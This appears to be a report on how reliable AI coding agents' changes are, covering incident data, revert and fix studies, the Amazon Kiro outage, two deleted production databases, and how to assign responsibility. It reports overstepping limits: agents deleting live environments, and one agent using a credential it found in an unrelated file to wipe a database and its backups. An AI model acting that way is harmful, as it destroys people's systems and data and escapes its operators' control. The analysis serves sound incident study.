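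Developers also completed 66.2% more epics, which are large pieces of work that usually take several weeks. A firm could reasonably accept some extra incidents in exchange, depending on how serious they were.

Churn, which Faros defines as lines deleted divided by lines added in a quarter, rose by 861%. Developers may have been accepting AI drafts and then replacing them, or they may have been clearing out old code that had been too much work to change. Faros acknowledges that its data can't separate these explanations. A company could tell them apart by checking how old the deleted lines were.

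### What the Faros comparison can show

Comparing each company with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a bank and a games studio. But AI use rose over the two years, so the low-use quarters must mostly be the earlier ones. Anything else that changed over the same period could have affected the results, including growth in users, staff cuts or better recording of incidents. A stronger design would compare teams that adopted AI early with similar teams that had not yet adopted it, using data from the same months.

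The headline figure is also hard to reconcile with the others. If incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents rose by 57.9% in the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros found that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. The two incident figures may come from different sets of companies, since Faros required data from only six companies to report a measure.

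Averaging percentages across teams could also explain the mismatch. Suppose one team goes from one incident per 100 pull requests to six, a rise of 500%, and another goes from ten to nine, a fall of 10%. The two percentages average to a 245% rise, but if both teams merge the same number of pull requests, their combined incidents rise by only 36%. If Faros averaged this way, a few teams with very low starting rates could account for much of the 242.7%.

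The first report describes that figure as a more than threefold rise in the probability of an incident. Faros corrects this in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, explaining that the figure is a ratio and that not every incident comes from the latest merge.

The later figures are more consistent with each other. A 125.4% rise in monthly incidents and a 14.5% rise in incidents per pull request would mean that teams merged about twice as many pull requests, much as Spotify did. Faros suggests that individual changes may now be safer than they were during the first wave of adoption, but that depends on the baseline for the 14.5% rise. If the baseline is from before teams used much AI, a rate of 1 incident per 100 pull requests would have risen to only about 1.1, well below the 3.4 implied by the first report. If the baseline falls within the latest 12 months, the 14.5% may come on top of the earlier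 rise, and the rate would be about 3.9.

Faros did not adjust its bug figures for the size of pull requests. In the first report, bugs per pull request rose by 28.7% while the size of pull requests grew by 51.3%, so bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. The later figures imply a similar fall. These calculations are rough because the averages may cover different teams, and a lower rate per line is not an improvement if the agent wrote many unnecessary lines. Still, much of the rise in bugs per pull request could come from developers putting more code into each one.

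Fewer than 1% of the pull requests came from agents that started work without a person, so the comparison is mainly about developers who use AI tools. It doesn't identify which changes AI wrote. It also counts unreviewed merges and incidents separately, so it can't show that the unreviewed changes caused the incidents.

Faros sells software that measures and governs AI coding, and its report recommends the kinds of guardrails it sells, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies have a problem they can't see without measurement. The data are good evidence that many of its customers have more incidents than before, but weak evidence of how much of the increase AI caused.

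### How often projects reverted agents' changes

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests opened in public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Agents opened 33,596 of them and people opened 4,027. He followed merged changes for 90 days.

| Author | Merged changes | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
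| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. The revert rates for the other three agents did not differ detectably from the rate for people. The pooled rate for all five agents is about 7.7%, but it mainly reflects Codex, which wrote three quarters of their changes.

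Codex's advantage may partly reflect which repositories its changes came from. Kraishan took the human changes from 810 repositories that also had agent-written ones, but those repositories contained only 9,750 agent pull requests, so at least 8,000 of the Codex changes must come from other repositories. If fewer people work on the same files in those other repositories, fewer people are likely to notice a fault and revert it.

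The method for finding reverts is also crude. For each change, Kraishan looked at later commits to the file that the change had edited most, and flagged those whose messages indicated a revert. This would apparently also count commits that undid somebody else's change to that file, and it would miss rewrites whose commit messages didn't indicate a revert.

He also searched the added code for security smells, patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's (odds ratio 0.63). Passwords and other credentials in the code accounted for much of the difference, appearing in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's.

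This is encouraging, but pattern matching can only find suspicious lines that are present. It would not detect that the new refund page never checks whether the user works for the shop.

Claude Code's pull requests had more smells (9.5%), but they were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people. Size instead favors Claude Code in Kraishan's churn measure, because he divided the number of later commits by the number of changed lines. The median was 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Before the division, the difference in later commits was negligible.

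### How often merged changes needed a fix

Counting reverts misses faults that teams repair in place. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for these repairs in pull requests from the same collection and period, but only from more popular repositories. They first found later pull requests, merged within 30 days, that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files. They then used an AI model, which they had checked against human judgements, to identify which of these repaired the earlier change.

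Of 4,505 agent-written changes, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one that was verified in the second step. Most later fixes to the same files were therefore repairing something else, which is a reason to be cautious about Kraishan's revert counts too.

Over the same months, 3.68% of agent-written changes and 2.34% of human-written ones needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real, but it amounts to one to two extra fixes per 100 merged changes. About half of the fixes arrived within a week.

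Skipped reviews probably don't explain the gap, because agent-written changes were reviewed slightly more often than human-written ones in the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared. Reviews of the agents' changes could still have been less thorough, or the agents could have made more mistakes before review. Teams may also be more willing to merge an imperfect change when an agent can fix it in a few minutes.

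Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes among the agents (5.5%), although it had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study. The two results are compatible if teams tended to repair Codex's changes instead of reverting them. But the samples differ, and neither study could assign the same tasks to each agent. A team that chooses an agent by revert rate alone could easily be misled.

The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent-written changes, and people opened 27.4%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human-written changes. "The same agent" means the same product, which doesn't imply any memory of the earlier change or sense of responsibility for it. In many cases, a person presumably noticed the fault and asked the agent to fix it. The figures show who produced the fix, but not who found the problem or who would have answered for it if nobody had found it.

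Using the same agent to repair the feature also carries a risk. If it got the voucher rule wrong because the request never mentioned vouchers, it may make the same assumption again. The study counted fixes but did not test whether they worked.

All these pull requests predate August 2025, and current agents are considerably more capable. The results are more useful for showing how the choice of measure changes the answer than for estimating how often today's agents fail.

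### Failures that leave no record

A change can fail without anyone reverting it, fixing it or reporting an incident. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed speed-up, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

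Some of those behavioural differences may be harmless. But a maintainer who merged one of the nine ineffective changes would have no obvious reason to revisit it, since the program still worked and the change was described as a speedup. Measured by revert and fix rates, it would count as a success.

Qi and colleagues also re-ran 23 rejected changes, and only six of the claimed improvements held up. Maintainers may therefore have been somewhat better than chance at choosing what to merge. However, the merged and rejected changes can't be compared directly, because the researchers selected them differently and tested the rejected ones in a smaller pilot.

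### Surveys that report outages

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. Of these, 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools.

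A large company would probably report at least one such incident even if AI-written code were safer than human code, so the 81% doesn't show that AI-written code is riskier. Suppose one AI-written change in 1,000 causes an incident, compared with one human-written change in 500. A company that merges 1,700 AI-written changes in six months would still have an 82% chance of at least one incident. The survey question doesn't compare AI-written code with human code or account for the number of changes.

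The respondents also had to decide whether AI was to blame. A respondent who knows that an agent wrote the faulty line may call the incident AI-linked, even if a person gave the agent the wrong instruction or the fault was just as likely in human-written code.

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 technology leaders. According to Faros's summary of the results, 78% of organisations had seen production incidents rise, yet 94% of leaders rated AI-written code above human code at review. The leaders may be overrating the code because it reads well. But as the Spotify example suggests, they could also be right about individual changes even as total incidents rise. Detailed accounts of single failures, such as the reported incidents at Amazon, can help explain how a fault got through, but not how often that happens.

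### Whether careful review prevents harm

Few data sets record both how carefully someone reviewed a change and what happened once it was in production. Experiments such as the one by Tufano and colleagues measure how many planted faults reviewers find, but the code never reaches production. Faros has records of reviews and incidents, but its published comparison doesn't match reviews to incidents for individual changes.

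Takerngsaksiri and colleagues came closest to connecting review with later fixes. Across all repositories, agent-written changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received slightly fewer comments and other review activity. Within a single repository, however, changes with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, even when the researchers accounted for the number of files. Time in review made no clear difference.

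Reviewers comment more on difficult changes, which are also more likely to go wrong, so the link between comments and later fixes doesn't show that review causes faults. A renamed variable might get no comments and never fail, while the refund feature gets 20 comments and still has a fault that everyone missed. The number of commits in a change was an even stronger warning sign. A change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. Changes that needed several rounds of work before the merge apparently tended to need more work afterwards.

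A study could avoid this problem by assigning extra review at random. Someone would rate the risk of each change, and a random half of the changes at each risk level would then go to a second reader for an hour. Every change would still get its usual review, so the study would be safe to run on a live product. The company would also record which files each reviewer opened and whether the reviewer had written the request.

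For the next 90 days, investigators would trace every bug, revert and incident back to the change that introduced it, without knowing which changes had received the extra hour, and record how much damage each fault did. To test whether automation bias contributed, they could show half of the second readers the agent's summary and any AI review comments at the start, and the other half only after they had read the code. If the first group missed more faults, the AI's output would be the likely cause, because both groups would have the same time and incentives.

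One busy team could detect a difference in follow-up fixes. If 4.5% of changes normally need a fix and the extra hour of reading halves that, the study would need about 1,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A team merging 120 pull requests a week could supply both groups in about four months, and the extra reading would cost about $100,000 at $100 an hour. Incidents are much rarer. If they follow one change in 500 and the extra hour halves that too, the study would need about 23,500 changes in each group, which would take the same team seven and a half years. Only a very large company, or several companies sharing their records, could measure the effect on incidents directly.

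## How blame was assigned in reported incidents

Few companies have enough incidents to run such a study, so public debate about coding agents relies heavily on individual failures. The best known happened at Amazon. The company and the reporters who saw its internal documents gave conflicting explanations, differing more over which of several causes to blame than over what happened.

### The Cost Explorer disruption

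In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their spending, failed in one region in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, was involved. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro make changes and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

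In a post on 20 February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The engineer was using a misconfigured role (a set of permissions for working on a system). Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It added that no customers had asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack, another technology news site, that the role had broader permissions than expected and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action.

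Amazon called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and its post did not say whether Kiro had chosen the deletion. The clearest contradiction concerns the earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Kiro requests approval by default, so either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro to skip the request. Neither side has said which. If the engineer approved it, that may have been a commission error, like those of the paid testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If Kiro was configured to skip the request, nobody had a chance to judge the deletion before it happened, and a clearer approval prompt would not have helped.

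Amazon says it has since added many safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During one, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon then planned a "deep dive" into the outages at a weekly operations meeting.

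An Amazon briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that the damage spread widely. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the note named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. The Financial Times saw both versions of the note and reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or someone may have found the claim was wrong. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also wrote that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI.

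In a second rebuttal on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Yet in the same post Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. The two statements are consistent only if "the cause" means the missing limit on the damage, not the advice that led to the error.

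The briefing note and the rebuttal also cover different periods. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, which excerpts a Business Insider report on an internal memo, dates the trend to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's denial covers about a week of outages. The denial could therefore be true even if AI-assisted changes contributed to the earlier incidents.

Business Insider's figures suggest that Amazon lost far fewer orders in the incident linked to AI than in an outage three days later. On 2 March, shoppers saw incorrect delivery times, and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. An internal review named Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as one of the primary contributors, according to *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a repost of Business Insider's summary. The outage on 5 March led to the loss of an estimated 6.3 million orders,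 and an internal document attributed it to a production change that had bypassed the formal documentation and approval process. The 2 March incident, which may be the one that Amazon says involved AI tools, accounts for about 2% of the orders lost in the two.

### The disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times reported that Treadwell's email announced a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get sign-off from more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists, and denied in its rebuttal that it had introduced any new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

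Amazon seems to have tightened approval for code changes in general. NDTV, also citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If that rule applies whether or not AI helped, Amazon could truthfully deny having an AI-specific rule while still requiring more review of AI-assisted changes. Alternatively, Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, and the published accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

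Other publications nevertheless repeated the rule as fact. The Wharton commentary *Governing AI Agents* quotes Amazon's explanation about the wiki but still says the company introduced additional senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes. The contested explanation of the outages has spread in the same way. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident database, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code. The entry is dated the day before Amazon's rebuttal. Researchers who count incidents from such a database would include this one as a failure of AI-written code, although Amazon says it was not.

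### Five layers of cause

Several things had to go wrong for the reported damage to occur, and each points to a different repair.

| Layer | Cost Explorer | Retail incident involving AI advice | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action | Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate an environment | An AI tool gave advice based on an outdated wiki | Improve the agent, block destructive actions, update the wiki |
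| The engineer's acceptance | Engineers reportedly let Kiro work without intervening | The engineer followed the advice | Show sources and consequences more clearly, train engineers |
| Permissions and limits | The role allowed more than expected | Amazon's systems let the error spread too far | Narrow the role, release changes in stages |
| Second approval | Peer review for production access became mandatory only afterwards | Lacking or bypassed in some recent incidents, though perhaps not this one | Have software refuse changes without a second approval |
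| Pressure to adopt | Reported targets for AI use | Reported targets for AI use | Change the targets |

The evidence for the last layer is the thinnest. eWeek's *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports that Amazon has dashboards showing whether engineers meet minimum daily targets for AI use, but no published account shows that the engineers in these incidents were trying to meet one. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", but this is one person's impression and doesn't describe either incident.

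In the Cost Explorer case, a change to any one of the first four layers might have prevented the disruption. Calling it "user error" singles out the permissions or the engineer's acceptance, while calling it "AI error" singles out the agent's action. "User error" can also conflate two people, because the engineer who used the role may not have set it up. If another team had made the role too broad, retraining the engineer would leave the same permissions in place for the next person.

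A company that blames an incident on user error will probably fix its access settings and add peer review, which would help prevent mistakes by both people and agents. But the agent would remain just as likely to choose to delete something wherever it had permission, including at other companies. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the agent.

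Blaming AI error leads instead to a better agent or to extra checks on AI-assisted changes, such as the disputed sign-off rule. Those checks would not stop a person from deleting the same environment by hand. They might also have missed the wiki incident, since an engineer who follows an AI tool's advice may not think of the resulting change as AI-assisted.

Amazon argued that any tool with the same role could have caused the disruption, but tools may differ in how often they would do so. Suppose engineers use an overly broad role for 10,000 jobs a year and wrongly delete one environment. If an agent takes over those jobs and wrongly deletes ten environments a year, the switch to the agent accounts for nine of the ten deletions, yet narrowing the role could prevent all ten. AI can therefore be responsible for most of an increase in incidents even when changing access settings is the best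 fix.

Whether the engineer in the wiki incident showed automation bias depends on what they would have done without the AI tool. They might also have followed the outdated page if they had opened it directly. But wiki pages usually show the date of their last edit, and an AI tool's answer can leave it out. Amazon could test this by giving some engineers the page and others the AI's answer, then comparing how many in each group notice that the advice is old.

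### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev, who built DataTalks.Club, an online community of more than 100,000 learners, lost its production database in early 2026 while using Claude Code to work on a second website. He managed the servers and databases with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes them to match a written description. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said his first mistake was to reuse part of the existing network for the new site to save money. Nolan reports that, because of a setup error on a new laptop, the automation then could not distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. The automation erased the production system, including years of course data.

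Terraform normally gives its user a chance to catch this kind of error, because `terraform plan` lists the proposed changes before `terraform apply` carries them out. Grigorev wrote that he "let Claude Code run terraform plan and then terraform apply" instead of going through the plan himself. The passage is quoted in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), an online discussion of his post-mortem.

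Grigorev blamed himself. Nolan quotes him as writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it both make and carry out the changes had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. This fits the weak form of automation bias, since he could easily have read the plan first. He teaches Terraform, so lack of knowledge can't explain the mistake. He eventually restored the data with help from AWS support.

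PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the Cursor coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent did this with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential didn't work. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production data. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses and hadn't realised that it also allowed deletions. Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too.

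Crane blamed "systemic failures" at Cursor and Railway. He also published what he called the agent's written confession, which listed the safety rules it had violated. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked to explain itself. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises treating such details with skepticism. A record of the commands the agent ran would be much better evidence of what happened, but it wouldn't show who should have prevented it.

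TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more of the responsibility on PocketOS, for using the agent with production-level access instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. According to Crane, nobody gave the agent that access for the task. But the company had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Railway recovered the data and added a delay to deletions, according to Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The delay should give people time to cancel mistaken deletions, but it doesn't stop an agent from searching files for credentials.

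In both cases an agent destroyed a live system without anyone checking the destructive step. The Financial Times described something similar at AWS. Grigorev blamed himself, Crane blamed his suppliers, and Amazon, which made the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service, blamed the user's access settings. Differences in the facts explain some of this disagreement, and each party's interests may also play a part. Grigorev's admission is the easiest to believe because it reflects badly on him, though it doesn't show that Claude Code behaved well. Reviewing a pull request would not have saved either database, because the agents did the damage while they were still working.

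### Outages without AI agents

Some large outages resemble these but have no known AI involvement. On 12 November 2026, a defect in Microsoft's network gateway servers disrupted Outlook, Teams and other services for almost 24 hours. The defect came from a July update that had passed load testing (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The tests had focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe. The defect lay dormant for more than three months, until traffic rose while some servers were out of service. By then, Microsoft could not quickly remove it using the usual ways of reversing a change.

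Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff (2026) accepts this in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, but he still treats that month's outages as a warning about unreviewed AI-written code. He concedes that nobody can trace any of them to such code. He may be right to worry about how much code goes unread, but these outages can't directly support that concern. They show that a fault can pass its tests and cause widespread damage even when no AI agent is involved.

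Microsoft also changed its explanation within days. Its preliminary report attributed the loss of nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but its 20 November report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes the loss to planned maintenance. Early explanations of an outage can change for ordinary reasons, so the phrase deleted from Amazon's briefing note is weak evidence both that AI caused the retail outages and that Amazon covered it up.

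## Assigning responsibility when an agent proposes a change

Amazon, Crane and Grigorev each assigned blame after the damage was done, when each had a stake in who was blamed. A team can settle much of the responsibility beforehand by working out who can prevent a fault and who should deal with it if it happens.

Suppose the shop's refund feature goes live with its voucher error. A customer pays for a $50 coat with $30 by card and a $20 voucher, returns the coat and gets $50 in cash. The shop meant to pay back $30 and reissue the voucher. By the time an accountant notices, the shop has paid out $20,000 too much. The developer didn't mention vouchers in the request, the agent guessed how to handle them, and a colleague approved the change.

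### Who could have stopped the fault

Holding people responsible for a fault is fair only to the extent that they knew about the change, could have stopped it, and had time to check it.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the change | Power to stop it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer who instructed the agent | Knows the purpose, perhaps not the code | Can discard the draft | Usually the most, unless many drafts arrive at once |
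| The colleague who approved it | Sees the code and its description | Can withhold approval | Perhaps 15 minutes |
| The payments team, which runs the service | May hear of it only when something breaks | Can reverse it, and sometimes block its release | Little before release |
| Management | Knows the number of changes, not their content | Can halt releases or pay for more checking | None for a single change |
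| The agent's vendor | Knows how often the agent makes such guesses | Can change the agent, but not this draft | None for this change |

The developer comes closest to passing all three tests, but nobody passes them easily. Managers know nothing about the voucher rule, yet they decide how much time everyone else has to learn it. The vendor could make the agent ask about payment methods before writing refund code, which would help thousands of customers, but the vendor can't know what this shop wants.

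The agent can't be held responsible for an error, even one it wrote. It can help fix the error if someone asks, but it has no job or money to lose. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, quotes an old IBM training line: "A computer can never be held accountable."

### Repair, explanation, blame and liability

Responsibility for a faulty change can mean four things. The first is repairing the fault, which takes access to the system and the skill to change it, possibly at night. The second is explaining what the change was for and how it got through. The third is blame, the judgement that a person should have acted differently. The fourth is legal liability, a duty to compensate whoever suffered the harm.

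Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation that exists beforehand, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to others. An engineer can therefore be responsible for repairing the refund code without being able to explain the decisions behind it.

In the example, the payments team's engineer on duty could stop the refunds, the developer could explain the request, and the company would bear the loss. Perhaps nobody deserves much blame. Making one owner accountable for everything is simpler, but it works badly if the only person who can explain the change has no access to the live system.

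### Four rules applied to the refund change

**The submitter answers for every line.** Under this rule, the developer must explain and fix the voucher error as if they had written the code themselves. The developer saw the request, the agent's questions and the draft, so nobody is better placed to explain them. The rule also gives the developer a reason to read the draft carefully, though careful reading may not reveal that the request left out vouchers.

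**A second person must approve.** A colleague who knows how the shop handles vouchers might catch the omission, although a second crew member made no detectable difference in Skitka's flight simulator study. After a failure, the submitter and the approver can each blame the other.

This rule also depends on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as the second person. When GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025, it stopped developers from approving pull requests they had asked the agent to make. But a reviewer who tells the agent how to rewrite the refund code and then approves the rewrite is still partly approving their own request.

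**The team running the service owns the result.** A payments team, for example, has to maintain its service's code for years, so it has a strong reason to keep out anything it can't understand. Osmani asks how the engineer on duty will debug a change at 2 a.m. if its author can't explain why it works. The rule is unfair, though, if other teams can merge changes without the payments team's consent, so the team also needs a veto. Much of this conflict disappears when the people who write the code also run it.

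**Responsibility goes to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.** This idea comes from the economic analysis of law, where Guido Calabresi called that person the "cheapest cost avoider." Suppose the shop makes 1,000 changes a year to its payment code, and ten of them cause a $20,000 loss. An hour of anyone's work costs $100.

| Prevention | Cost in the first year | Faults prevented | Cost per fault prevented |
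|---|---|---|---|
| Developers spend 15 minutes writing the payment rules into each request | $25,000 | 5 | $5,000 |
| Approvers read each change for another hour | $100,000 | 5 | $20,000 |
| The payments team spends 40 hours building a check that blocks any refund larger than the cash paid | $4,000 | 8 | $500 |

With these invented figures, the payments team is responsible, although it neither wrote nor approved the change. If its manager refused to give it the 40 hours, the manager is responsible instead. Responsibility would also depend on the fault, because blocking large refunds would not fix a page that fails to check whether the user works for the shop. Somebody has to make these estimates before the failure, since almost any fault looks easy to prevent once people know what it was.

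The rules conflict less if each one governs a different duty. The submitter can be responsible for explaining the change, the team running the service for repairing it, and whoever can most easily prevent a failure for building the safeguard. The second approver then acts as a control and answers only for the quality of the review.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over a complex system but takes the blame when it fails, shielding the rest of the system from blame.

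Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, applies the idea to developers. If an agent spreads a task over more steps than a developer can inspect, the developer may have to answer for results they had no meaningful way to prevent. Melo argues that holding developers responsible is fair and effective only when they have a matching degree of control. A review too rushed to change anything doesn't count as control, even if the record shows an approval.

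The same arrangement exists for self-driving cars. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, describes how the Danish traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the human driver remained responsible. A driver who hasn't needed to intervene for months is in much the same position as a developer approving the hundredth harmless command.

Reviewers can protect themselves by refusing a change. According to Osmani, the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request because nobody had the capacity to review it, although the code wasn't necessarily bad. An employee whose manager is waiting for the feature may find it harder to refuse. A company that names an owner for a change should therefore ask whether that person could have rejected it without suffering for it.

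Melo proposes recording what the agent did, why it did it and who approved the work, with human checkpoints in suitable places. Such records could clear a developer of blame if they never had a chance to intervene. But they don't give developers more time to read, and a long log of an agent's steps adds to what they have to check.

The usual reply is that someone still has to be in charge. If the shop held nobody responsible because nobody had full control, the wrong refunds might continue while each team waited for another to act. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability can erode when computer systems weaken their users' sense of moral agency. Telling developers that nobody is responsible for the agent's changes would encourage that erosion.

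The reply is convincing for repair and explanation, because someone has to do those jobs whoever was at fault. It is much weaker for blame, because a company can't know in advance who will deserve criticism, even if it has already decided who will answer the alarm.

### Whether accountability reduces errors

Naming an owner should also make that person check more carefully. In the main experiment on this, "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used a simulated flight task. According to *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, the experiment found that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Wilkins reports that both omission and commission errors fell.

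It therefore matters what people have to answer for. A team that asks reviewers to justify the faults they missed is copying the conditions that worked. Asking only why a pull request took two days makes reviewers accountable for speed instead, and may lead to faster approvals.

Results from professional pilots are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were during simulated flights and found no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Professional pilots may also have felt responsible already, so the experimenters' instructions changed little.

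A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. Accountability seems to have helped more with the less reliable aid, which needed more checking.

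Wilkins points out that in the earlier experiments a researcher was present as an authority figure, unlike on most working days. He told half of 40 people to expect an interview and the other half that nobody was collecting data, then had them all play a computer game with an automated partner. The two groups differed in how they shared resources and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The second group may just have taken the game less seriously because they had been told nobody was collecting data.

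A review of the research that Wilkins cites found the benefits of accountability strongest when people learned they were accountable before deciding and did not know their audience. A developer who learns only after an outage that they were the accountable owner can no longer improve the decision to accept the change. If developers know they will answer to a manager eager to release the feature, they may prepare arguments for releasing it.

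According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias appears to vary with the task and the interface as well as with accountability. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Making a reviewer answerable for a 1,000-line change gives them a reason to read it but doesn't shorten the time needed to do so.

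### The case for blameless reviews

In a blameless incident review, the people involved describe what they did and knew, and investigators look for the conditions that made the failure possible. The investigators start by assuming that most people acted reasonably given the information and time they had, and they don't use the review to decide on punishment.

The case for this is partly practical. Only the colleague knows whether they read the refund change before approving it. If admitting "I didn't open the file" could cost them their job, they will probably say they read the code and missed the error. The company may then pay for training in spotting errors, although the colleague needed more time because they had 11 other changes to review that afternoon.

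Blameless reviews are compatible with the experiments on accountability. The students in those experiments had to answer for their performance, but none could lose a job over it. This suggests that expecting to explain a decision can improve it even when the penalty for a mistake is small. Under a blameless system, the developer would still have to explain the voucher error to colleagues and help fix it.

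One objection is that removing penalties also reduces the developer's share of the loss, which is already small. An approver who has plenty of time and habitually approves changes unread may not mind explaining the occasional failure. A company can treat that case like any other neglect of duty, and can also keep penalties for lying to the investigation. But employees have to believe that the company will keep to these limits. If managers fire an engineer soon after a candid review, others won't be candid in the next one.

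### What open source projects require

Open source projects have to publish their rules because anyone can send them a change. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI help and 22% discouraged it. Just over half (51%) required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a human to be involved.

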